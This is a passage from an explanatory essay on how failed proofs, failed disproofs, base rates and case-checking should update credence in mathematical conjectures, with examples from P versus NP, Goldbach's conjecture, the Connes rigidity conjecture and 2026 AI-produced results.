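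Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the method could never find the counterexample, perhaps because it tries only small cases and the counterexample is enormous. If the claim is false, the chance that n attempts all fail is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^n, which never falls below one half. The likelihood ratio therefore stays below 2 and the credence below two thirds.

| Failed attempts | Credence if the attempts are independent | Credence if the method has a one-half chance of being useless |
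|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.67 |

If there is a probability u that a method could never disprove a claim even if it were false, no number of failed disproofs by that method can multiply the odds that the claim is true by more than 1/u. Likewise, failed proofs can't divide those odds by more than 1/u, where u is now the probability that the method could never prove the claim even if it were true.

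Trying a different method is therefore worth more than repeating one that has failed. If the claim in the example is false, ten failures raise the probability that the method is useless from 0.5 to 0.90. An eleventh attempt would then have a 0.02 probability of finding a counterexample, compared with 0.10 for a first attempt with an unrelated method of the same quality.

The problem of colouring the plane shows how much the method can matter. The goal is to find the fewest colours that can cover the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with a collection of 1,581 points that needs at least five colours, and Jaan Parts later reduced the collection to 509 points. A natural way to rule out five was to look for a bigger collection that needs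 six.

OpenAI's proof of September 2026 ruled out five colours in a different way, as Gasarch (2026) explains in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*. It showed that any colouring with five colours would yield another with a certain regularity property, and that no such colouring exists. Gasarch at first assumed that OpenAI had found a larger collection of points. By a theorem of Nicolaas de Bruijn and Paul Erdős, a finite collection that needs six colours must exist, but it may be far too large for any computer search to find. Anyone who took the failure to find one as evidence that five colours are enough should have allowed for that.

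### Difficulty and truth

Failures to prove and disprove a claim are evidence about whether it is true only if one would have been harder to find than the other. If a proof and a disproof would have been equally hard to find, a and b are equal and cancel. Mathematicians might then rightly object that the failures measure only how difficult the problem is.

Goldbach's conjecture could be much easier to refute, if false, than to prove, if true. If it failed at a fairly small number, a computer would have found the counterexample, whereas a proof may need an idea that nobody has had. Refuting the twin prime conjecture would also take a proof, so proving and refuting it are closer in difficulty, and a long failure to do either should move the credence less.

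A more technical objection is that people have to make b up, which Shalizi (2021), in *Bayesianism in Math: No Dice*, considers crippling. If the conjecture is true, b also describes an impossible situation. But people can estimate b from how much effort it took to refute other false claims. Horvitz and Klein obtained b this way, although a famous conjecture has far fewer closely similar problems than a random logic problem does.

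The estimate will often be a wide range. If a is 0.1 and b could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, a credence of 0.5 should rise to between 0.56 and 0.75. The AI then knows that its credence should rise, but only roughly by how much.

An AI can also easily overestimate how much effort has gone into the claim itself. *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (Barak, 2012) discusses Uriel Feige's hypothesis about random lists of clauses so long that almost certainly no assignment satisfies them all. The hypothesis is that no fast algorithm can reliably certify that such a list has no solution. Nobody had found such an algorithm, which Barak says could count as significant evidence, "but the question is how hard people have tried". Physicists and programmers had studied random clause lists intensively, but mostly shorter ones, which do have solutions, so most of that effort did not test Feige's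 hypothesis.

Barak's essay also contains a credence that moved too far because attempts to find evidence for a conjecture failed. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, states that a certain approximation problem is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If it were true, one would expect some examples of the problem to defeat every fast algorithm. Researchers kept constructing candidates, but a family of algorithms known as sum-of-squares solved them. Barak found it remarkable that hard examples were so difficult to find, and guessed that the conjecture was false. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in 2026, which Gasarch (2026) discusses in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. Barak gave no numbers, but in effect he had overestimated how easy it would be to find hard examples if the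 conjecture were true.

### Very long proofs and undecidable claims

A true claim may have no proof short enough for anyone to find. So a, the probability that the effort would have found a proof if the claim is true, depends on two other probabilities. It equals the probability that a proof of manageable length exists if the claim is true, multiplied by the probability that the effort would have found it if it exists. If these are 0.4 and 0.75, a is 0.3. A perfect search for manageable proofs would raise a only to 0.4.

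No computer program can calculate, for every statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, it could also decide whether any statement has a proof by checking every possible proof up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all statements. Searchers can therefore never be sure from the statement alone that they have covered all the plausible lengths. Horvitz and Klein met this difficulty in first-order logic.

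Failed attempts at both proof and disproof also make it more likely that a claim is undecidable. Suppose an AI assigns a probability of 0.45 to a claim being provable from the usual axioms, 0.45 to it being disprovable, and 0.10 to it being undecidable. Mathematicians then search for a proof and a disproof, with a 0.9 chance of finding either one if it exists, and find nothing. The first two probabilities shrink to 0.045 each, while the third stays at 0.10. Dividing by their total of 0.19 gives 0.24 for a proof, 0.24 for a disproof and 0.53 for undecidability.

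How undecidability bears on a claim's truth depends on the claim's logical form. A finitely refutable claim such as Goldbach's conjecture must be true if it is undecidable, because any counterexample would disprove it. The AI should therefore count the whole probability of undecidability towards truth. Its credence in the claim rises from 0.55 to 0.76, even though mathematicians searched equally well for proofs and disproofs. If they kept searching without success, using a method that would eventually find any counterexample, the credence would approach 1.

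Even if the twin prime conjecture is undecidable, it could be true or false, so the AI has to divide the 0.53 between the two. If it splits the 0.53 evenly, its credence in the conjecture stays at 0.5. Some mathematicians doubt that the continuum hypothesis has a truth value at all. Shalizi makes a related point about statements that hold in some interpretations of the axioms and fail in others. They have no unambiguous truth value, he says, and proving more theorems can't change their probability. An AI can still keep separate credences that a statement is provable, disprovable or undecidable, and raise its credence in undecidability when attempts to prove and disprove the statement fail.

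P ≠ NP resembles the twin prime conjecture in this respect. A comment under Aaronson's *Reasons to believe* (2006) mentions a specific program that finds solutions quickly if P = NP. Such a program runs every possible program in parallel, giving each a share of the time, and checks their outputs. If any of them is fast, the combined program is also fast, apart from a constant factor that may be astronomically large. So if P = NP, computer scientists already have the algorithm and lack only a proof that it works. That proof might not exist, and if P ≠ NP, a proof of that might not exist either.

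### The dispute over P versus NP

A proof of P ≠ NP would establish a *lower bound*, a theorem that every algorithm for some problem needs more than a certain number of steps. To disprove P ≠ NP, someone would have to give a fast algorithm for a problem such as finding 300 people on a social network who are all friends with one another, and prove that it works. People have tried and failed to do both for more than fifty years, and most complexity theorists (computer scientists who study how hard problems are to solve) believe that P ≠ NP.

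Emanuele Viola decided that P = NP after worrying about it for half his life, according to *Theory of Computing*'s *About the Author* page. *NP is Hard* (Fortnow, 2018) summarises his argument that complexity theory has produced surprises before and that researchers have proved far fewer important lower bounds than they have found algorithms. Ryan Williams, who gives P = NP a probability of 20%, reasons similarly. On this view, if P ≠ NP were true, the long effort to prove lower bounds should have gone better.

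Fortnow replies that we should expect few lower bounds whether or not P = NP, because a lower bound has to rule out infinitely many algorithms, while an upper bound needs only one. He also accuses Viola of picking out the surprises and ignoring the great majority of theorems that turned out as expected. In terms of the formula, Fortnow thinks a is close to zero, so failed proofs of P ≠ NP hardly count against it.

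The formula also shows that this disagreement can explain little of the gap between Williams's and Aaronson's estimates. *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* (Aaronson 2014) puts the probability of P ≠ NP nearer to 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, than to 50%. Williams's odds are 4 to 1. For failed proofs alone to reduce 99 to 4, 1 − a would have to be about 0.04, which means a 96% chance that someone would already have proved P ≠ NP if it were true. Hardly anyone who knows the field would accept this figure, so Williams and Aaronson must differ mainly about b or about the starting odds.

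### Unproved lower bounds elsewhere

A doubter can also point to theorists' failure to prove statements much weaker than P ≠ NP. Many of these concern *circuits*, networks of simple logic gates that compute an answer from a fixed number n of input bits. Krajíček (2020), in *Small circuits and dual weak PHP in the universal theory of p-time algorithms*, calls the failure to prove even a lower bound of 10n gates notorious. He takes this as a reason not to dismiss the hypothesis that circuits of some fixed polynomial size, such as n^5, can solve every problem in P (the problems that a computer can solve quickly).

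But Krajíček's hypothesis implies that P ≠ NP. If P and NP were equal, P would also contain a much larger family of problems called the polynomial hierarchy. Ravi Kannan proved that for any fixed power of n, some problems in this family need more gates than that. P would then contain those problems, which would contradict the hypothesis. So even someone who concludes from the missing lower bounds that small circuits are surprisingly powerful needn't become more confident that P = NP.

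Richard Lipton, who had long been open-minded about P = NP, reached a related conclusion in *P=NP: Perhaps I Change My Mind* (2017). He and Kenneth Regan had realised that P = NP would itself imply strong lower bounds for some larger classes of problems. There would therefore be true lower bounds that nobody can prove whether or not P = NP, so failing to prove lower bounds is little evidence either way.

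### What the barriers contribute

Theorists know a good deal about why attempts to prove P ≠ NP fail. Aaronson's survey (2017) names three barriers, which are theorems about the limits of certain kinds of proof.

The *relativization* barrier applies to proofs that would still work if every computer could consult the same oracle, an extra source of answers. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others, so no proof of this kind can settle the P versus NP question in either direction. *Algebrization* extends the barrier to proofs that also use certain algebraic methods.

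The *natural proofs* barrier concerns arguments that a problem is hard because it has some easily recognised property that random functions have and easy functions lack. Such an argument would provide a way to tell the output of strong ciphers from random data, and thus to break them, so it must fail if strong ciphers exist. Strong ciphers can exist only if P ≠ NP, but we can assume P ≠ NP without circularity when estimating *a*, because *a* is the probability of a proof if P ≠ NP is true.

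The barriers lower a but don't change the other inputs. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5, sets b at 0.75 and, not knowing about the barriers, sets a at 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.25 = 2 and the credence rises to 0.67. If learning about the barriers lowers a to 0.02, the ratio becomes 3.92 and the credence 0.80. The barriers are not themselves evidence for P ≠ NP, but they remove most of the evidence against it that the failed proofs provided.

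A barrier to lower bounds can also make P = NP harder to prove. *Consistency of circuit lower bounds with bounded theories* (2019) studies PV, a weak theory of arithmetic restricted to concepts a computer can evaluate quickly. If PV cannot prove certain circuit lower bounds, then it cannot prove P = NP either. Such a barrier would lower b as well as a, but only for proofs within PV.

### How good the search for algorithms has been

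In *Reasons to believe*, Aaronson answered people who wanted to treat the two failures alike. If P = NP, he could see no good reason why nobody had found a fast algorithm, whereas if P ≠ NP, the reasons for the missing proof are well understood. He replaced that essay with his 2014 one, which explains in more detail why b should be high.

Researchers have shown that tens of thousands of problems have fast algorithms, and that tens of thousands of others are *NP-complete*, which means that a fast algorithm for any of them would prove P = NP. Many problems have come close to belonging to both groups. In the set cover problem, the goal is to choose as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they include all n items. A simple fast algorithm never uses more than about ln n times the minimum number of sets. Theorists later proved that a fast algorithm guaranteed to do even 1% better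 would make P equal to NP. The algorithm and the hardness proof come from unrelated lines of work, but both give exactly the same threshold, ln n. Aaronson regards each such match as a test that P ≠ NP could have failed.

These tests are not independent. Lipton (2014), in *Could We Have Felt Evidence for SDP ≠ P?*, points out that the fastest algorithm for an NP-complete problem might take n^(2^1000) steps. P would then equal NP, but nobody would have found the algorithm while trying to improve an approximation. If there is a 5% chance, given P = NP, that it holds only through algorithms like this, all the near misses together cannot multiply the odds of P ≠ NP by more than 20, and a credence in P ≠ NP that starts at 0.5 cannot rise above about 0.95.

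In October 2026 theorists learned that an algorithm can exist even after decades of failed attempts to find it. The algorithm was for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies a list of three-part clauses like those in Horvitz and Klein's experiment. The *exponential-time hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Researchers tried and failed to do better for 27 years before OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, as Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model found.

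Decades of running 3-SAT programs had no chance of revealing OpenAI's algorithm, so they provided no evidence against its existence. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Only the theoretical search could have found it, and that search was less likely to find a refutation than it seemed, since Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes a simpler one that appeared within a month.

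In his essay, Aaronson cited coincidences between running times as a sign that 3-SAT needs exponential time, and this part of his case has failed. Fortnow's remark in 2018 that complexity theory had seen no major surprises since the early 1990s is also out of date. Both should now lower b for P versus NP. The change may matter a good deal to someone who was very confident. If a is near zero and the prior is 0.5, lowering b from 0.99 to 0.90 reduces the credence from 0.99 to 0.91.

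The new algorithm is still far from proving that P = NP. Its running time grows only slightly more slowly than 2^(cn), and a proof of P = NP would have to bring that down to a fixed power of n. Fortnow also notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for other NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem.

A month later, in November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. This lower bound, which had resisted proof for more than four decades, is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists had thought of it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Anyone who had taken the long failure to prove it as strong evidence that it was false would have been misled.

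The failed attempts on VP ≠ VNP also shared an approach. A well-known programme by Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni used algebraic geometry, but Fortnow (2026) observes in *VP ≠ VNP* that Anthropic's proof uses essentially none. He adds that the result provides no technique for handling the full power of computation, so it makes a proof of P ≠ NP little more likely.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow says he still believes P ≠ NP and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He compares using language models on the problem to asking many cavemen to cooperate on reaching the moon. If he is right, *a* will stay near zero however long the machines try, and their failure to prove P ≠ NP will be no reason to doubt it. A reader, Patrick, replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months or days, and that nobody can be so sure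 what this would achieve. If Patrick is right, *a* will rise and continued failure to find a proof will start to count against P ≠ NP. The exception is if the same machines are also failing to find a fast algorithm that they would probably have found if one existed.

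## Where the starting credence comes from: how often conjectures prove true

An AI accounts for failed attempts by multiplying its prior odds, so it needs a starting credence. The usual source is a *base rate*, the share of comparable conjectures that turned out to be true. Deciding which conjectures are comparable is difficult. Goldbach's conjecture is a claim about prime numbers, a claim that a finite calculation could refute, and a problem that mathematicians have failed to settle since 1742. Each description puts it in a different *comparison class*, and the base rates of these classes may differ widely.

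### Why famous conjectures mislead

A list of well-known conjectures is the easiest class to look up, but it can overstate how often new conjectures prove true, because a conjecture usually becomes well known by surviving many attempts to settle it. Suppose mathematicians propose 1,000 conjectures, half of them true. Within a year they refute 450 of the 500 false ones, because counterexamples are often easy to find, and prove 250 of the 500 true ones. That leaves 250 true conjectures and 50 false ones. In a list of these survivors, 83% of the entries would be true, although the base rate for new conjectures was 50%.

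A new conjecture should start at 0.5, and one that has survived a year of such effort should stand at 0.83. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, the two-sided formula gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5, which also raises the credence from 0.5 to 0.83. Taking 0.83 from the list and then applying the formula to the same year of failures counts those failures twice and wrongly gives 0.96.

A narrow class resembles the conjecture more closely but contains fewer cases. A common compromise is to add imaginary cases to the narrow class, with the proportion of true ones set by the broad base rate. Suppose half of all conjectures are true, but four of the five settled conjectures in a small subfield were true. If the broad rate counts as ten extra cases, five of them true, the estimate for the subfield is (4 + 5)/(5 + 10) = 0.6 instead of 0.8. The more similar base rates tend to be across subfields, the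 more extra cases should be added.

### A random sample of new conjectures

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, avoided relying on famous conjectures by sampling at random from OpenConjecture, their dataset of conjectures from mathematics papers posted online since February 2026. Language models filtered out statements that were proved in the same paper, mentioned only as background, or taken from problems already settled. This left 1,924 conjectures, mostly in combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry. The team drew 200 papers at random and then one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures did not dominate. Seven subject areas had only one conjecture each in the sample, so it cannot give base rates by subject.

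OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 conjectures first. It received the whole paper, could search the web, and had to return a proof, a counterexample or a verdict of "unresolved". It was warned not to assume that a statement was true because someone had conjectured it. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the unresolved conjectures, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that remained. These two models had no web search, and worked from the earlier attempts and an extract of the paper. The median cost per conjecture ranged from $0.41 to $1.71, depending on the pass.

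The three passes produced 70 candidate counterexamples and 55 candidate proofs, and left 75 conjectures unresolved. A new instance of the model that had found each solution then reviewed it, and 84% of the solutions survived review. The share was between 80% and 85% in the first two passes, and all 17 solutions from the third pass survived. The rates below include the candidates that failed review.

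| Pass | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Proofs as a share of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 (24.5%) | 33 (16.5%) | 40% |
| 2: GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 11 (9.3%) | 42% |
| 3: GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 (6.5%) | 11 (12.0%) | 65% |

The counterexample rate roughly halved with each pass, even though the models became stronger. The proof rate fell and then recovered, so by the third pass proofs outnumbered counterexamples. We would expect this if the early passes had removed most of the false conjectures, so that a larger share of the remaining ones were true.

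But the balance hardly moved between the first two passes. The whole shift came in the third, which used a new generation of model. If GPT-6 Astra Pro is better at long proofs, it would have produced the same shift from an unchanged pool. Running it on all 200 conjectures from the start would help to separate the two explanations. The model also had the earlier attempts to draw on, and seven of its 11 proofs built on them.

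The numbers are also small. Distributing the 55 proofs at random among the 125 solutions would give the third pass 11 or more about 6% of the time. The fall in counterexamples may also mean that the remaining ones are harder to find, rather than fewer. In the first two passes, model reviewers said that about 60% of the counterexamples that passed review were examples a specialist would have on a standard list. In the third, they said that five of the six required a less obvious choice.

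Nor do the counts fix the base rate. If every candidate solution is correct, at least 55 of the 200 conjectures are true and at least 70 are false, so the true share lies somewhere between 27.5% and 65%. Where it lies within that range determines a and b for the three passes together, and hence the credence that a survivor deserves:

| Assumed share of the 200 that are true | a (chance of proof if true) | b (chance of disproof if false) | Credence in a conjecture that survived all three passes |
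|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The share of proofs among the solutions, 55/125 = 0.44, is a correct estimate of the base rate only if a and b are equal, as the second row shows. With the same data, raising the assumed base rate from 0.40 to 0.60 changes a survivor from probably false to probably true.

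Jenne and colleagues warn against reading their figures as the rate at which models solve open problems. The solver and the reviewer were instances of the same model, so they may share errors, and the team did not ask experts to check the solutions. They ran only GPT models and did not measure how much the results vary between runs. Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that later papers had settled, although three of these included an independent argument. That matters for judging the models' originality but not for estimating a base rate, because whether a conjecture is true does not depend on who proved it first.

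Many of the conjectures had probably received little attention before the models tried them. Jenne and colleagues note that authors also publish conjectures that nobody has attempted or that they expect to see progress on soon. The sample is therefore a reasonable comparison class for a new conjecture in a recent paper, but a poor one for Goldbach's conjecture.

### Refuting a statement its author didn't mean

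Some of the counterexamples were suspiciously simple, such as the trivial group, which has a single element, and a graph with a single vertex, which the model's answer labeled a "literal counterexample". Many of the models' answers also listed changes to the conjecture that would rule the counterexample out, and Jenne and colleagues suspect that some authors had meant the amended version. A model reviewer classified a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two passes as probably due to imprecise wording by the conjecture's author. In one case, it attributed the counterexample to a missing geometric hypothesis.

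Such omissions bias the count toward refutations. Leaving out a hypothesis makes a general claim stronger, because the claim then has to hold for more objects, so it can make a true conjecture false but not a false one true. If just 16 of the 70 counterexamples don't refute the conjecture as intended, proofs outnumber refutations by 55 to 54. If all 16 came from the first two passes, the share of proofs there rises from 41% to 48%, which also weakens the apparent shift in the third pass.

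An AI should therefore keep separate credences in the statement as written and in the conjecture its author meant. Suppose its credence in the intended conjecture is 0.6, and it gives a 0.2 chance that the author left out a condition without which the statement fails. The written statement is then false with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. If the AI learns only that the written statement is false, it should lower its credence in the intended conjecture to 0.12/0.52, or about 0.23. It can usually tell from the counterexample whether the intended conjecture fails too. If the counterexample satisfies every condition the author had in mind, the credence falls to zero, and if it violates the missing condition, the credence returns to about 0.6.

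Allowing for misstatements, 0.5 is a sensible starting credence for a new conjecture from a recent paper, though the data would also support anything from about 0.3 to 0.7.

Errors can also enter after the author has stated a claim correctly. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a review of ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, describes an objection to a step in one of the proofs. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The altered formula looked false and may have had a counterexample, but it was not the formula in the paper, so the objection had to be withdrawn. Jenne and colleagues ran a similar risk in their second and third passes, when they used a model to extract the definitions and assumptions that each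 conjecture needed. A model reviewer often found the extracts incomplete.

A claim can also change when it is translated into Lean, which is why experts vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the theorem in a paper can differ from the achievement advertised in its announcement.

### The Connes rigidity conjecture

One of OpenAI's ten results refuted a conjecture that Alain Connes proposed in the early 1980s. The conjecture concerns groups, which are collections of operations, such as rotations, that can be combined and undone. Every countable group gives rise to a *von Neumann algebra*, an algebra of operators that may retain less information than the group. Weisstein's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* states the conjecture as the claim that the algebra determines the group completely if the group has two properties. The first is that every conjugacy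 class (a set of elements that play equivalent roles) is infinite, except the one containing only the identity. The second is Kazhdan's property (T), a strong form of rigidity.

OpenAI constructed infinitely many different groups that have both properties and share the same algebra. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives a different counterexample, a pair of groups found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou had a draft by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement.

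Mathematicians could still disagree about how much of Connes's idea the counterexamples had refuted. When he proposed the conjecture, the main known infinite groups with property (T) were *lattices*, discrete groups that sit inside continuous groups of symmetries in a particularly rigid way. Mathematicians later found many others, and according to Zhou they came to regard the original conjecture as too broad. Cyril Houdayer formulated a narrower version, which says roughly that the algebra of a "higher-rank" lattice determines the continuous group around it. Neither counterexample uses lattices of this kind, so neither refutes Houdayer's version.

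The original conjecture is nevertheless false. Sienicki and Sienicki found only one detailed assessment of OpenAI's chapter, and it reported no substantive error. They add that the disproof no longer depends on that chapter, because Zhou's independent argument confirms that the conjecture fails, though not that there is an infinite family of counterexamples. Weisstein's reference entry now lists the conjecture as disproved.

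These counterexamples differ from the trivial group because they satisfy every condition Connes wrote down. The conjecture therefore counts as refuted in a base rate. But someone who cares about lattices should not treat the refutation as applying to Houdayer's version. Mathematicians already doubted that property (T) was enough by itself, and the counterexamples show that it is not.

### Other counts of proofs and refutations

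Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues them on a website that has become a testing ground for AI. The catalogue held 565 solved problems and 652 open ones in August 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The solved problems include conjectures that were proved, conjectures that were refuted, and questions about how large something can be, which don't have a true-or-false answer.

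Even a complete split of the solved problems into proved and disproved would need careful interpretation. Bloom chose the most sensible reading of problems that Erdős had stated ambiguously, which should reduce the number of accidental refutations. The solved problems are also likely to be the easier ones. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved nine of 353 open problems, so a count of solutions would omit nearly all of that set. Some problems were also listed as open after they had been solved. In January a team led by DeepMind examined 700 problems listed as open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

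A much larger release followed in October 2026, when OpenAI published results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had given to a model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 counterexamples, or 21%, compared with 56% of the solutions in the OpenConjecture sample. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Leech and colleagues put general arguments in a separate group whether they prove or disprove a claim. The share of refutations is therefore at least 21%. About 63% of the 372 results are full solutions, and another 27% settle special cases. Complete Lean proofs are included for 42%, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

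OpenAI's model was working on major open problems, and earlier mathematicians would probably have found many of the easy counterexamples. This could explain why counterexamples make up a smaller share than in the OpenConjecture sample, although the models and the choice of problems also differed. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveys 38 groups of results chosen for the prominence of their problems. Five are labeled as counterexamples in their headings, and a sixth shows that Borsuk's conjecture, already known to fail in higher dimensions, also fails in dimension 9. Counterexamples therefore account for six of the 38 groups, or 16%.

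The range of possible base rates is as wide as the share of problems left unresolved. It spans 37.5 percentage points for OpenConjecture and about 91 for the October release, so the October results by themselves barely narrow down how many of the 4,000 conjectures are true. OpenAI's August announcement is even less informative because, as Willison (2026) pointed out at the time, OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success.

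An older collection appears in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) by Hisano and Sornette, who found dates for 144 of the conjectures on Wikipedia's list. By January 2012, 60 of these had been settled and 84 were still open. Hisano and Sornette also grouped proofs and refutations together.

| Collection | Settled | Proofs and refutations | Main effect of selection |
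|---|---|---|---|
| OpenConjecture sample | 125 of 200 | 55 proofs, 70 counterexamples | Misstated conjectures add refutations |
| Erdős problems | 565 of 1,217 | No split | Easier problems fall first |
| OpenAI's October release | 372 of about 4,000 | 78 counterexamples, plus any general disproofs | Earlier work had removed easy counterexamples |
| Wikipedia's list in 2012 | 60 of 144 | No split | Conjectures settled quickly rarely become famous |

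### How long conjectures stay open

Hisano and Sornette studied how long it takes to solve a conjecture. Two years earlier, Arbesman and Courtland had used 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. Critics objected that a sample of solved problems leaves out conjectures that are still open, which makes the typical time to a solution look too short.

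With the open conjectures included, the data roughly fitted a constant rate of 0.01 a year. At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being settled in any given year and a 39% chance (1 − e^(−0.5)) of being settled within 50 years, and the average wait is 100 years. If the rate is constant, a conjecture's age has no effect on its chance of being settled in the next year.

The evidence for this model is weak. Hisano and Sornette found signs that their list was missing many conjectures settled within a few years or decades, presumably because these never became famous. To reduce the problem, they dropped every wait shorter than 20 years. The number of conjectures had also been growing by about 2% a year, roughly as fast as world population, which makes long waits rarer in the data. With so few cases, they could not rule out other distributions in which the rate changes with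 age.

They nevertheless put the chance of settling P versus NP by 2024 at 41%. This is 1 − e^(−0.53), the chance of a solution within 53 years at a constant rate of 0.01 per year, counting from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years. For a problem still open then, the same rate gives only 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%, for the remaining 12.

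Data on how long conjectures take to settle do not show whether an old open conjecture is likely to be true, unless they separate proofs from refutations. Suppose half the conjectures in a class are true and mathematicians settle 39% of the class within 50 years. They could do so by proving 10% of the true conjectures and refuting 68% of the false ones, in which case a conjecture's staying open for 50 years should raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.74. If they instead proved 68% of the true ones and refuted 10% of the false ones, it should lower the credence to 0.26.

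A conjecture's age has also become a poor measure of how much effort has gone into resolving it. The conjectures in the OpenConjecture sample were mostly a few months old, and the models offered solutions to 125 of them at a median cost of less than two dollars a pass. A conjecture that nobody has looked at for 50 years may have received less effort than one that a strong model worked on yesterday.

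## What checking many cases shows

For some conjectures, the effort spent looking for a counterexample is easy to measure because a computer has tested one case after another. Tomás Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi tested Goldbach's conjecture on every even number up to 4 × 10^18 and found no counterexample. They tested no larger numbers, so how much the result should raise an AI's credence in the conjecture depends on where a counterexample would probably lie.

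### The size of the first counterexample

Testing cases one by one can refute a claim about all whole numbers but can't prove it. A search that finds no counterexample multiplies the odds on the claim by 1/(1 − b), where b is the probability that the search would find a counterexample if the claim were false. If the program makes no mistakes, b is the probability that the first counterexample lies in the tested range, assuming there is one.

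Calculating b requires a prior for the size of the first counterexample. One choice spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of the size, so that the first counterexample is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 10^98 and 10^99. Suppose the prior stops at 10^100. A test up to 10^18 then covers 18 of the 100 factors of ten, so b is 0.18 and a credence of 0.5 rises to 0.549. Extending the test to 10^19 raises the credence only to 0.552.

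That last step involves nine times as many numbers as all the earlier steps combined, and larger numbers take longer to test. The program in Llorente-Saguer's *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026) took 145 seconds on one graphics card to test the conjecture up to 10^12, and 3,246 seconds to test it up to 10^13.

| Tested up to | Credence if the prior stops at 10^20 | If it stops at 10^100 | If it stops at 10^1000 |
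|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.588 | 0.515 | 0.502 |
| 10^12 | 0.714 | 0.532 | 0.503 |
| 10^18 | 0.909 | 0.549 | 0.505 |
| 10^19 | 0.952 | 0.552 | 0.505 |

The upper limit on the first counterexample matters more than the amount of testing, and for most conjectures nobody knows what it should be. A prior needs no upper limit if its probability tails off gradually. For example, the probability that the first counterexample exceeds 10^k, if the claim is false, could be c/(c + k), where the first counterexample is equally likely to fall above or below 10^c. Testing up to 10^k without finding a counterexample then multiplies the odds on the claim by 1 + k/c.

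With this prior, we can answer both of Boolos's questions. If c is 20 and the credence starts at 0.5, checking a million cases raises it to 0.57. It passes 0.999 only after we have checked every number up to about 10^20,000. These figures are for a claim we know nothing else about, and a different c would change them.

A program may also miss a counterexample that it reaches, which lowers b. Llorente-Saguer had to correct two faults in the first version of the program and rerun the tests. Parallel threads changed the same words of memory at the same time, so one could overwrite another's change and leave a composite number marked as prime. An even number could then have passed the test with a pair of numbers that weren't both prime.

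### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a different way to turn a run of successes into a probability. If an event has happened in all n trials so far, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next. The rule follows from treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. The probability of n successes in a row is then the average of p^n over all rates p, which is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the value for n + 1 trials, 1/(n + 2), by the value for n gives (n + 1)/(n + 2).

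Goldbach's conjecture has passed about 2 × 10^18 tests, one for each even number up to 4 × 10^18. The rule gives the next even number a probability of only 5 × 10^-19 of failing. But after n passes, the probability that the next m numbers will all pass is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which falls to about one half when m equals n. The rule therefore gives about an even chance of a counterexample between 4 × 10^18 and 8 × 10^18. It also gives the conjecture itself a probability of zero, however many cases pass, because it starts by assigning zero probability to a success rate of exactly 1.

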